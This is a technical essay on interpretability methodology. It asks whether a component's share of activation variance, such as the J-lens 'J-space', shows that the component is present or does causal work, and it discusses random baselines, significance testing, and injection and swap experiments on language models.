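Geneticists divide the variation of a trait such as height into a part due to genes and a part due to environment. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, criticised the use of the sizes of these parts as a guide to what an intervention could achieve. The genetic part can be small because genes have little effect on the trait, or because everyone in the population happens to carry the same versions of genes that have a strong effect. The calculation cannot distinguish these two cases, and its result holds only for one population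 in one range of environments.

For a network, the population is a collection of texts. A component that carries the intermediate steps of arithmetic will have little variance on texts that contain little arithmetic, however much the network's answers to sums depend on it. Its share would be higher on a collection of arithmetic problems, even though the network was the same. Lewontin's objection applies more strongly here than in genetics, because the geneticists were dividing up the variance of the outcome, while a component's share is of the variance of the activations, which are only a cause of the outcome.

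Lewontin also argued that the contributions of interacting causes have no separate sizes. If two men lay bricks, we can count the bricks each has laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick is absurd. He made an exception for causes whose effects add up. A network's response is approximately additive close to a given activation, which is why the slope formula works there, but the effects of larger changes may not add up. For instance, one component may determine which earlier token a later layer attends to, while another determines what information the layer gets from that token.

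Lewontin's alternative was to measure how a trait responds to each combination of genes and environment. This is impossible for complex human traits because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. Researchers can easily do the equivalent with a network by keeping the prompt fixed, setting a component to a series of values and recording the output each time.

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, built on this criticism and defined the strength of a cause $C$ for an effect $E$ as

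$$E(C_1 \,\&\, W) - E(C_0 \,\&\, W)$$

where $C_1$ is the actual level of the cause, $C_0$ is the alternative of interest and $W$ is the background, which stays the same. In his invented data on plant heights, fertiliser accounts for 36 times as much squared variation as breed does. Yet a farmer would gain 3 units of height from a slightly better mix of fertilisers and 5 from switching entirely to the tallest breed. For a component of an activation, $C_0$ might be zero, the component's mean or its value for another concept, and $W$ is the prompt and the rest of the activation. The component has no single causal strength until someone specifies these.

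A third precedent concerns effects that add up over time. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much of the variance in a single turn at bat, which ends in a hit or no hit, comes from differences in skill between major-league baseball players. The average player gets a hit 27% of the time, and the standard deviation between players is about 2.5 percentage points, so the share is

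$$\frac{0.025^2}{0.27 \times 0.73} \approx 0.003$$

or about a third of 1%. The median guess among 61 psychologists at Yale was 25%. They were not wrong to think that skill matters, because it affects every turn at bat while luck tends to cancel out. Over 500 turns, skill would account for about 61% of the variance in players' averages.

Similarly, a component's small effects at many layers or positions might add up over a long answer. But Abelson restricted the argument to effects that do accumulate, and the argument assumes that the rest of the variation is luck. The rest of an activation is not luck, and its effects may accumulate too. The baseball case is therefore a reason to test a component on whole answers as well as on single tokens, but it doesn't give us grounds to expect that the component will matter.

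### Evidence from networks

Variance can also be a poor guide to importance when it is large, as shown by the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, which massive activations dominate in many models. Delisle and Tan edited the activation's coordinate along this component and measured cross-entropy, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the tokens that actually come next. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the coordinate raised the cross-entropy from 2.60 to 4.61, but replacing it with its average at the same token position left the cross-entropy at 2.60. The model's predictions evidently depend on the coordinate having a particular value at each position, but not on how that value varies from text to text. GPT-2 and two Gemma models gave nearly the same result. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, replacing the coordinate with its average raised the cross-entropy from 2.58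 to 4.44.

In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) looked for concepts in low-variance directions in 17 open models. They studied 27 concepts, most of them simple contrasts such as male and female or a verb and its past tense. To get each concept vector, they averaged the differences in final-layer activations between paired words. They then ranked directions by variance and measured how much of each concept vector lay along each direction. On average, half of a concept vector's squared length lay in the lowest-variance directions, which together held only 7% of the variance. For random vectors, the corresponding share was 24%.

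Acharya and colleagues measured variance across the rows of the unembedding matrix, not across activations, and they acknowledge that the activations' covariance might give a different picture. Their study therefore supports the idea that meaning can lie in low-variance directions, but it doesn't directly address shares of activation variance like the J-space's. Subtracting the vectors for the two words in a pair could also produce the pattern by itself, since it cancels whatever they have in common. To check this, they used directions from sparse autoencoders and linear probes, which involve no such subtraction, and found the same tendency in the models where these methods worked.

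They also split each concept vector into its parts along the 10% of directions with the most variance and the 10% with the least, injected the parts separately and measured how much worse the models predicted passages from Wikipedia. The high-variance part harmed predictions more in Gemma-2-2B and two Llama models. In Gemma-2-2B, it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 4.8%, compared with 1.8% for the low-variance part. Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B showed no such difference. The researchers chose which injection strengths to report after seeing all the results, which weakens the evidence somewhat. Because the test measures disruption, even the favourable results suggest only that editing concepts in low-variance directions harms fluency less, not that those directions have more influence.

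In a last experiment, classifiers identified a word's part of speech from either the 10% of directions with the highest variance or the 10% with the lowest. In six of eight models, the high-variance directions gave better accuracy, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, the low-variance directions were better, by 1.9 and 1.4 points, and this reversal persisted with the top and bottom 5% or 20%. Qwen3-4B fitted the majority pattern on English text but not on Chinese. Classifiers using all directions reached 78–86%, far above the 51–64% from either subset, so grammatical information is spread over the whole space and is at most slightly concentrated at one end.

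How often a direction is active is also an unreliable guide to its importance. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared this frequency with estimated causal effect in 20 sparse autoencoders of four types. Across all 20, the correlation was 0.24, well below the 0.70 they had set in advance as their criterion. In three of the types it was negative, between −0.70 and −0.10, so directions that were rarely active were more likely to rank among the influential ones. In the fourth type, TopK, it was +0.74. Sarkar and Deka explain that a TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest directions at each token, which ties how often a direction is active to how large its values are, and larger values raise the estimated effect.

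The negative correlations are more striking than they look because the estimated effect is an average over texts of slope times activation, and a direction adds nothing to that average where it is inactive. A rare direction must therefore have a large effect when it is active to get a high average. But the estimate is only first-order. It agreed well with the exact effect of substituting values from another run (a correlation of 0.84) but poorly with the effect of setting directions to zero (0.36).

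Firing rate also differs from variance. A direction that has the value 10 at 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere has a variance of 0.99, while one that has the value 1 at half of all tokens and 0 elsewhere has a variance of 0.25. The correlations show that rarity is no sign of unimportance, but not how influence relates to the share of variance.

A more direct test compares the effects of changes that leave the same share of variance explained. In 2024, an early experiment on GPT-2 replaced each activation with either a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction or a random vector at the same distance from the original. Both replacements therefore had the same squared error and explained the same share of variance. But in the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predicted probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. For the outputs of attention layers, the ratio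 was only 0.9 to 1.7.

The slope formula suggests an explanation. A random error is spread over all directions, including many that have little effect on the output, whereas a reconstruction's errors may be concentrated in directions that affect it more. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector, which supports the view that the errors are systematic.

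Dictionaries that explain less variance can preserve a model's behaviour better. *ReSAE* (2026) describes a method that first removes the linearly predictable part of the activations, then trains a sparse autoencoder on what is left. In Pythia-1.4B, the resulting dictionaries explained less of the variance than ordinary ones, but when their reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once, the model's cross-entropy stayed closer to its original value.

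### The case for the large components

High-variance components can also be important. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (ICML 2026), Deng, Jin and colleagues added a 24-dimensional linear channel alongside a sparse autoencoder in Gemma-2-2B. The channel could absorb whatever did not suit a sparse description, and it mainly absorbed the top principal components and a few coordinates with extreme values. Removing this part of the activation multiplied the cross-entropy by 7.5, while removing the 787 sparse dictionary directions most closely aligned with it multiplied the cross-entropy by only 2.9.

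The dense component also carries content. Removing it cut the accuracy of classifying exam questions by topic from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 topic-related sparse directions made almost no difference. A researcher who looked only at the sparse dictionary would have missed where most of this information was.

The size of the damage is harder to interpret. Removing the top 24 principal components, which span almost the same directions as the channel, multiplied the cross-entropy by 2.8, compared with 7.5 for the channel itself, so the result depends heavily on exactly what one removes. The experiment on Llama-3.1-8B also shows that deleting a component can severely damage the model's performance even if the component's variation from text to text is irrelevant. A classifier may likewise fail because its input has shifted, even if the information is still there. Still, Deng and colleagues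 give good reason to doubt that all of a model's meaningful activity is sparse.

Sun and colleagues reached a similar view by studying directions that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Some track position in a sentence or paragraph, and others seem to follow whatever the current topic is. Injecting a topic-following direction often shifted the model's continuation towards the subject it had appeared with earlier in the same text, but examples from other texts usually didn't help predict that subject. A component made of directions with fixed meanings, like the J-space with its one direction per token, is poorly suited to describing such activity.

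A further objection is that a component with 10% of the variance leaves most of the computation unexplained. If most directions affect the output, an account of a few of them is incomplete. Sarkar and Deka estimated that about 1,990 of the 2,304 dimensions at one layer of Gemma-2-2B matter causally on ordinary text. The interval around this estimate runs from 545 to 5,130, and its upper end is more than twice the number of dimensions in the layer. They trust the ratio of 86% more than the count, but the ratio is just as uncertain, because it is the count divided by a constant. Another of their measures, which gives less weight to directions with small effects, came to about 280. The objection holds despite this uncertainty, because even 280 dimensions are far more than the 25 or so J-lens vectors that describe one activation, although different activations use different vectors.

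### What a small share is evidence of

The objection is about coverage, and a small share of variance is good evidence that the J-space component covers little of what is in the activations. Someone who knew only that component of each activation would miss at least 90% of the variance across activations. Even a complete account of the component would not explain what the layer does as a whole.

To infer from a component's small variance that it has little effect, one also needs to know the slopes. If no direction has a slope above $s_{\max}$, a component with variance $\lambda$ along a single direction can contribute at most $s_{\max}^2 \lambda$ to the output variance, as long as it is uncorrelated with the rest. A small share of variance therefore limits the effect when the output is about equally sensitive to all directions. The results from DINOv2-S and from the reconstruction errors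 in GPT-2 suggest that networks are often far from meeting this condition. A component that does not vary at all over a set of prompts cannot explain why the answers to those prompts differ, but it may still be necessary for all of them.

Interventions can measure the slopes, but we have to combine those measurements with the component's natural size. When Gurnee and colleagues rescale the J-space component of a concept vector and its remainder to equal length, they in effect compare slopes. Before rescaling, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space component. If effects grow in proportion to length, the remainder would still have the larger effect at its natural length even if the J-space component had twice the effect at equal length.

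## Testing whether the component is there at all

Explained variance is evidence that a component is present only if it exceeds what an arbitrary dictionary of the same size would explain by chance.

### How much luck explains

A direction explains a share of a vector's squared length equal to the squared cosine of the angle between them. For a random direction in $d$ dimensions, this cosine is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 5,000 dimensions, one random direction explains 0.02% of the squared length on average, and 25 of them explain 0.5%.

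A sparse decomposition does much better, because it searches the dictionary for the directions that fit best. Among 100,000 random directions, the largest cosine is about 4.4 standard deviations above zero and the 25th largest about 3.5. The squares of the top 25 average about 14, so the squared cosines add up to

$$s = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{25} z_i^2 \approx \frac{25 \times 14}{5{,}000} = 7\%$$

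where $z_i$ is the $i$-th largest cosine, measured in standard deviations. The search has multiplied the fit by 14. The sum slightly overstates what the directions explain together, because 25 directions that all lean towards one vector also lean slightly towards one another. The joint fit is about $s/(1+s)$, or 6.5%, and an algorithm that re-ranks the remaining directions after each choice does a little better.

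| Dictionary size | Dimensions | Directions chosen | Sum of squared cosines | Joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 25 | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 25 | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 25 | 9.2% | 8.4% |
| 100,000 | 2,500 | 25 | 14.0% | 12.3% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 25 | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 16 | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 12.7% | 11.3% |

Halving the number of dimensions doubles the sum, but making the dictionary ten times as large adds only about two percentage points, because the tail of the normal distribution falls off quickly. In low-dimensional spaces, random directions can explain most of the variance. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) studied satellite data that a network had compressed to 64 numbers per pixel. Its main dictionaries had 1,024 directions, with about 16 active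 per pixel. By the approximation above, the best 16 of 1,024 random directions in 64 dimensions would explain about 60% of a random vector.

The finding that 6–7% of a concept vector lies in the J-space does not, on its own, show whether that component is mostly real or mostly due to chance. Neither this figure, which allows 16 J-lens vectors, nor the 10–15% for probes is reported with a random control. The chance level depends on the width of Sonnet 4.5's residual stream, which Anthropic has not published. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 5,000, chance alone would produce about 4.5%, which is most of the figure. With a width of 12,000, it would produce about 2%. Near-duplicate J-lens vectors, such as those for "limit" and "limits", lower the chance level because they leave fewer independent ways to fit the concept vector.

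How the J-lens works doesn't settle the matter either. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging Jacobians favours directions whose effects are large and stay similar across positions and contexts. This selection doesn't depend on how much activations vary along a direction, and the paper proves that a selected direction can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance.

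Which vectors the decomposition picks is better evidence that the component is there than any share of variance they explain, because the choice of vectors is much harder to attribute to luck. If the J-lens ranked 100,000 tokens at random, a token named in advance would be in the top five once in 20,000 readings. Gurnee and colleagues had a model copy an unrelated sentence while silently solving an arithmetic problem, and the answer reached the top five somewhere in the copied text on 95% of trials. Searching 200 combinations of layer and position would raise the chance rate to only about 1%. Some tokens are more likely to rank high than others, so a better control is the same text without the instruction. In that control, the target almost never became the top word.

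### Where the count of 25 comes from

For whole activations, Gurnee and colleagues do compare the J-lens with random directions. At each layer and position, they add J-lens vectors one at a time and record how much each improves the fit, then repeat this with random directions. They define the J-space's "occupancy" as the number of vectors after which the next J-lens vector improves the fit less than the next random direction does. Occupancy is near zero in the first third of the layers, then rises to a plateau of about 25 in the median case. The excess of at most 10% is measured with the number of vectors set to each layer's median occupancy.

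In the example with 5,000 dimensions, the 25th random direction adds about 0.24% of the variance. The criterion would stop there if the next J-lens vector added less than that. Occupancy is therefore the number of vectors that add more variance than random directions do, and it leaves out concepts that are present more faintly.

The number also shouldn't be read as a count of ideas, because several tokens can describe facets of one object or scene. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues suspect that reading the J-space through output tokens inflates the number for this reason (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). Later experiments support this. After reading the single word "shark", the model also had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" among its J-lens words. When it read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far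 were present at any point across all layers combined, and only one or two at a single layer.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the control only as a random set of the same size, which is not enough detail. This most naturally means a random dictionary as large as the vocabulary, searched in the same way. If "size" instead meant 25 random directions without a search, the control in the example would explain 0.5% instead of 6.5%, and nearly all of what the search explains by luck would remain in the excess over the control. They also don't say which distribution they drew the directions from, which can matter just as much.

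The near-zero occupancy in early layers is mildly reassuring, because it means the criterion isn't met everywhere. But the J-lens vectors at those depths collapse into a small subspace, so they might fit poorly even if the layers held plenty of verbal content. Independent replication would help. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced several of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but he doesn't list occupancy or the share of variance among them in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026).

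### Which kind of chance

"Random" can mean several things, and each baseline rules out a different alternative to a real mechanism. They are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to beat.

| Baseline | What it preserves | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random directions | Size of the dictionary | A large dictionary always fits somewhat |
| Covariance-matched random directions | Also the activations' high-variance directions | The dictionary points where the variance is |
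| Rotated copy of the dictionary | All angles between its directions | Clusters and near-duplicates produce the result |
| Shuffled data | The network and the dictionary | The readings are unrelated to the particular text |
| Untrained network | Architecture, inputs and analysis | The result does not depend on anything learned |

Comparing a finding with isotropic directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere, is a weak test, but some published findings fail it. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues re-examined a prize-winning account of how language models arrange concepts geometrically and obtained similar results from a random baseline. Two random directions in 5,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so two concepts can be expected to lie nearly at right angles by chance alone.

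The next baseline uses random directions with the same covariance as the activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to generate them, which is to estimate the covariance from 100,000 tokens, draw vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance, and rescale them to length 1. Suppose the activations vary equally in 500 of 5,000 dimensions and not at all in the others. The random directions then lie in those 500 dimensions, and the best 25 of 100,000 explain about 41% of an activation, compared with 6.5% for isotropic directions. A dictionary that favoured the same 500 dimensions would therefore beat the isotropic control by a wide margin, even if it represented no concepts.

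The J-space's excess of up to 10% could partly come from this if the control was isotropic. Gurnee and colleagues used a covariance-matched baseline to test whether the directions of a sparse autoencoder line up with a few J-lens vectors, so it should be easy to repeat the variance measurement with that kind of baseline.

A rotated dictionary is a useful control for searches. Gurnee and colleagues searched a transformer's attention heads, which move information between token positions, for ones that copy J-lens vectors faithfully and strongly. They ranked the heads on both qualities and kept the top 1%. The top 1% would stand out for any set of vectors, so they repeated the entire selection for a randomly rotated copy of the J-lens vectors and for several other sets of directions. Each control therefore had the same chance of producing high scores by luck. The heads selected for the real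 vectors still scored clearly higher on both measures.

Rotating the dictionary also turns it away from the high-variance directions, so a rotated copy can be easier to beat than a covariance-matched set. Rotating it in the whitened activation space and then undoing the whitening avoids most of this problem.

Shuffling breaks the link between a reading and the text it came from, which provides the control needed to interpret how often two readings occur together. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to keep two concepts in mind while copying a sentence. When one concept was among the top ten J-lens words at a token, the other was too 46% of the time. The figure was 53% when they took the second reading from a different prompt, so the 46% is not evidence of coordination. With a concept and an arithmetic problem, the figure was 9%, compared with 29% in the control, so in that case the two contents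 do seem less likely to appear at the same token than they would by chance.

### Untrained networks

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found "active" spots in its brain. They had tested thousands of small regions, and the activity disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They propose treating an explanation as an estimate in a statistical model, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternative accounts of what the network computes. They also warn that some questions have no unique answer, however much data one collects.

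In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and had a language model describe what each direction responded to. The descriptions predicted the directions' activity about as well as they did for trained transformers, and the usual quality scores were broadly similar too. This can happen because text is already highly structured and a random network passes much of that structure on. A direction that responds to one word, for example, can exist without the transformer having learned anything.

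The J-space can account for a large share of the variance in activations even in an untrained copy of a network. In some transformers, a single table converts tokens to vectors at the input and vectors to token scores at the output. Before training, the layers of such a network may change the residual stream very little, so the averaged Jacobian is close to the identity and the J-lens vectors are close to the rows of that table. Each activation is then roughly the vector for the current token, and a single J-lens vector explains most of it. But nothing in the untrained network would lead it to produce "spider" from a question about an animal that spins webs. A good test of the J-space against an untrained network would therefore compare both how much variance the lens explains and how often it recovers unstated intermediates.

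Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the sparse autoencoder instead of the network. They trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with one part frozen at random values: either the dictionary directions or the weights that decide when each direction is active. In a third version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts from a few directions (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). Their explained variance was 0.79 against 0.85.

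Some of this follows from the size of the dictionary, which had 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions on Gemma-2-2B. The formula above implies that the best 160 would explain roughly 40% of a vector with no structure. The third version, "soft-frozen", is a weaker check than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that point, about 30 times the typical value for a random direction in this space. Much of what it represents may therefore be learned, so only the completely frozen versions test how much chance can explain.

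A simulation in the same paper shows that an autoencoder can fit its data well and still miss most of the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

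A random baseline has to be run on the same measure that supports the claim, because random dictionaries match trained ones on some measures but not others. Benson and colleagues' trained autoencoders left one-eighth as much variance unexplained as the random dictionary did on one of their two data sets. But each direction matched few known kinds of land cover whether the dictionary was trained or random, so this apparent purity came from sparsity rather than learning.

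### When a direction is too weak to find

The occupancy criterion resembles parallel analysis, a much older method that Horn (1965) introduced in *A Rationale and Test for the Number of Factors in Factor Analysis* to decide how many principal components of a set of psychological tests to keep. Some components of pure noise look large in any finite sample, because a sample always contains accidental correlations. Parallel analysis therefore generates uncorrelated random data with as many rows and columns as the real data, computes the principal components, and averages the variance at each rank over many repetitions. A real component counts only if its variance exceeds the average for random components of the same rank. Many later users require it to exceed the 95th percentile instead.

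Random-matrix theory gives the noise level without a simulation. Take $n$ independent samples of $d$ uncorrelated numbers, each with a variance of 1. Marchenko and Pastur showed in 1967 that, when $n$ and $d$ are large, the variances along the sample's principal components spread out between

$$\left(1 - \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \left(1 + \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2$$

With 5,000 dimensions and 20,000 samples, they range from 0.25 to 2.25, although every true variance is 1.

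Now suppose that one direction has a true variance of $1 + \theta$. Work following Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) established that this direction produces a component above the noise only if $\theta$ is greater than $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 0.5 in the example. Below the threshold, the sample's leading principal component is nearly at right angles to the real direction. Above it, the squared cosine between the two is

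$$\frac{1 - (d/n)/\theta^2}{1 + (d/n)/\theta}$$

Principal component analysis would therefore not detect a direction with a variance of 1.4. It would recover one with a variance of 2, with a squared cosine of 0.6 between the estimated and true directions.

A variance of 1.5 is only 0.03% of the total here, so a component can be detectable even when it accounts for a tiny share of the variance. Detection depends on how far a direction's variance rises above the variance of the surrounding directions, and on the number of samples. If each of 1,000 prompts supplies only one independent sample, the threshold for $\theta$ rises from 0.5 to 2.2.

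This limit applies when a researcher must find the direction from the activations' variance. J-lens vectors come from the network's derivatives, so a researcher can test each one as a fixed hypothesis. For normally distributed data, the estimated variance along a fixed direction has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$, or 1% with 20,000 samples, so a variance of 1.4 is unmistakable. A method that doesn't derive its directions from the variance can therefore find components that principal component analysis would miss, which is an argument for the J-lens.

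Real activations violate the assumptions behind these formulas. Their background variances are far from equal, nearby tokens are not independent, and massive activations give some coordinates extremely heavy tails. Parallel analysis can also be too strict when the first principal component dominates. It usually rescales every column to a variance of 1, which fixes the total variance. If the first component accounts for 90% of that total, the others average only a tenth of the variance they would have in pure noise, so real structure among them may fail the test. Removing the first component and repeating the analysis on what is left fixes this.

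### What a p-value needs

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one under the chance baseline. To compute it for the J-space, one could generate 99 random dictionaries, run the same decomposition with each, and count how many explain at least as much as the J-lens vectors. If none does, p is 1/100, because the real dictionary counts as one of the hundred. It's easy to get the inputs to this calculation wrong.

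The most common mistake is to treat tokens as independent. J-lens words tend to persist from one position to the next, so neighbouring tokens partly repeat the same evidence. With $m$ tokens per text and a correlation of $\rho$ between tokens of the same text, the effective sample size is the number of tokens divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For 1,000 texts of 128 tokens and a correlation of 0.1, the 128,000 tokens are equivalent to about 9,300 independent ones. Resampling whole texts accounts for this correlation automatically.

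For claims about concepts in general, even prompts may be the wrong unit to count as independent trials. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 swaps of one concept for another, and 76 gave the predicted answer. If the swaps were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would be about 33–47%. But 42 of the 48 swaps between countries succeeded, and none of the 48 between number words did. With only four categories, the success rate for a fifth could be almost anything. Likewise, a claim about language models in general needs testing on several independently trained models.

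Searching creates further false positives. Testing 100,000 J-lens vectors at 25 layers means 2.5 million tests, and with a cutoff of 0.001, about 2,500 would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so an overall rate of 5% requires a p-value below 0.00000002 for each. This is stricter than necessary if many of the vectors are nearly alike. An alternative is to shuffle the labels, repeat the entire search, record the largest result, and do this a thousand times. For the same 5% rate, the largest result with the real labels must exceed at least 95% of the largest results from the shuffled searches. This method accounts for correlations between the tests.

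A result found by searching also looks larger than it is, because luck helped select it. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the directions, layers and number of vectors on one set of prompts and measuring the result on another. The J-lens partly avoids it because its vectors come from general text, not from the prompts used to test it. Researchers lose that advantage if they pick the layer with the most striking words and then report those words as evidence.

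A correctly run statistical test does not help if it tests the wrong null hypothesis. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected the 100 directions whose activity differed most between reasoning and other text. The differences were large, but reasoning text also contains more words like "wait" and "therefore". When the researchers inserted a few such words into ordinary text, 45–90% of the selected directions responded, depending on the model, layer and data. Their procedure has a mild form of the search problem, because they classified each direction by its strongest response to several kinds of insertion. The result still shows that a difference in a direction's activity between reasoning and other text does not establish that the direction responds to reasoning.

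Testing on held-out prompts also can't show whether a component depends on the random starting point of the training run that found it. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which only 30% of an autoencoder's directions recurred in a second run on Llama-3-8B. Another study they cite found that the subspaces spanned by the directions recur much more reliably than the directions themselves. In *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations, only 1–2% of directions had a close match in another run. How well an autoencoder fits the activations is a poor guide to its consistency across runs. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which trained two types of autoencoder on an image network, one type explained 95% of the variance and had a consistency of 0.67, where 1 is perfect, while the other explained 96% and had a consistency of 0.90.

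A component can pass a significance test in every run and still be unstable. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), edits along a chosen direction from each of 15 dictionaries had a larger effect than random edits of equal length, but changing only the random seed shifted the size of the effect by up to 18.4 percentage points. The J-lens has no random start, so the equivalent check is to compute it from two separate sets of texts. Retraining the language model itself is a harder test. The directions would differ, but the occupancy, the excess share and the recovery of intermediates should replicate.

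In a very large sample, almost any difference is statistically significant. With 10 million independent observations, a correlation of 0.001 has a p-value of about 0.002, although it accounts for only one millionth of the variance. No trained dictionary is exactly equivalent to a random one, so with enough tokens the J-lens vectors would differ significantly from any control, in one direction or the other. The size of the excess over the control, with a confidence interval computed over prompts or concepts, is more informative than its p-value, although it doesn't settle how large an effect has to be to matter.

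## Testing whether the component does causal work

A component can pass every test against chance and still have no effect on the model's behaviour, because later layers may not use it. Researchers usually start with injections and swaps, which show whether changing the component is enough to change behaviour. They then use ablation to test whether the behaviour depends on the component.

### Injecting and swapping

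An injection adds a vector $v$ to the activations $h$, so that $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it what it detected. While the model processed the user's message, they injected the J-lens vector for one of 100 concepts, such as "lightning". The model named the injected concept in most trials. The word did not appear earlier in the reply, so the vector doesn't make the model output the word regardless of context.

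This result may not carry over to other models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) repeated the main J-space experiments on three open models. In Qwen3.6-27B, no injected concept rose above rank 173 among the model's predictions. In Ouro-2.6B, a much smaller model that runs its 48 layers four times in a row, the injected concept became the top prediction in 31% of cases.

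Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, measured how strong an injection must be to change a model's answer. For each question, they found the word that most often topped the J-lens readings in the last ten layers. They then added or subtracted its vector at the end of the prompt, in steps of 1% of the activation's length. In three open models and on five sets of questions, wrong answers changed at smaller strengths than correct ones. On one set, Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers changed at an average of 4% of the activation's length, and its correct answers at 13%. But the last ten layers include those where the J-lens mostly tracks the next token, so the experiment provides more evidence about the model's output than about its intermediate steps.

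A swap makes a more specific prediction than an injection, because it should change the answer to one particular alternative. Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the J-lens vectors of the source concept, "spider", and the target concept, "ant". The swap is

$$V = [\,v_s \;\; v_t\,], \qquad c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + \alpha V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The columns of $V$ are the two vectors, and $V^{+} = (V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$ is its pseudoinverse. The two numbers in $c$ are the weights for which the weighted sum of the vectors best approximates the activation. The function $\sigma$ swaps these weights, and $\alpha$, normally 1, sets the strength of the intervention.

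Suppose, with invented numbers, that both vectors have length 1, that their inner product is 0.5, and that the activation's inner products with "spider" and "ant" are 6 and 3.6. Most of the 3.6 comes from the overlap between the two vectors, and the pseudoinverse corrects for it:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 - 0.5^2}\begin{pmatrix} 6 - 0.5 \times 3.6 \\ 3.6 - 0.5 \times 6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

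Exchanging the two coordinates means subtracting 4.8 times the "spider" vector and adding 4.8 times the "ant" vector. The inner product with "spider" becomes 3.6 and the one with "ant" becomes 6, so the activation now resembles "ant" as much as it used to resemble "spider". Without the pseudoinverse, one would exchange the inner products instead, subtracting only 2.4 times the "spider" vector and adding only 2.4 times the "ant" vector. Both inner products would then be 4.8, so the activation would resemble both animals equally. The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same, and it should include most of the information that the question is about legs.

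Gurnee and colleagues make this edit at every token position and over a band of layers. A single edit often isn't enough, because later layers can recompute the original concept from the prompt. The effect is visible in Ouro, which makes repeated passes. When Wang and Reid swapped concepts only during the second pass, 21% of swaps gave the predicted answer, compared with 38% when they continued the swap through all the remaining passes. In the failed trials, the new answer typically ranked 7th after the second pass but 44th by the end, with the original answer back in first place.

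The simplest swap experiment tests whether swapping vectors changes what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of fourteen categories and then name it in a single word. When the model was about to name soccer, swapping the vectors for "soccer" and "rugby" made it name rugby. Over many trials in which the swapped-in target was not among the model's ten most likely answers, the swap moved it into the top five 88% of the time. Wang and Reid's figure for Qwen3.6-27B was 69%.

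Two-hop prompts are a harder test because the swapped concept never appears in the output. On 50 such prompts, swapping the concept for a random one from the same category made the predicted answer the model's top choice in 54% of trials in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Wang and Reid got the predicted answer on 47 of 90 prompts in Qwen3.6-27B, which answered only 57 of the 90 correctly without the edit.

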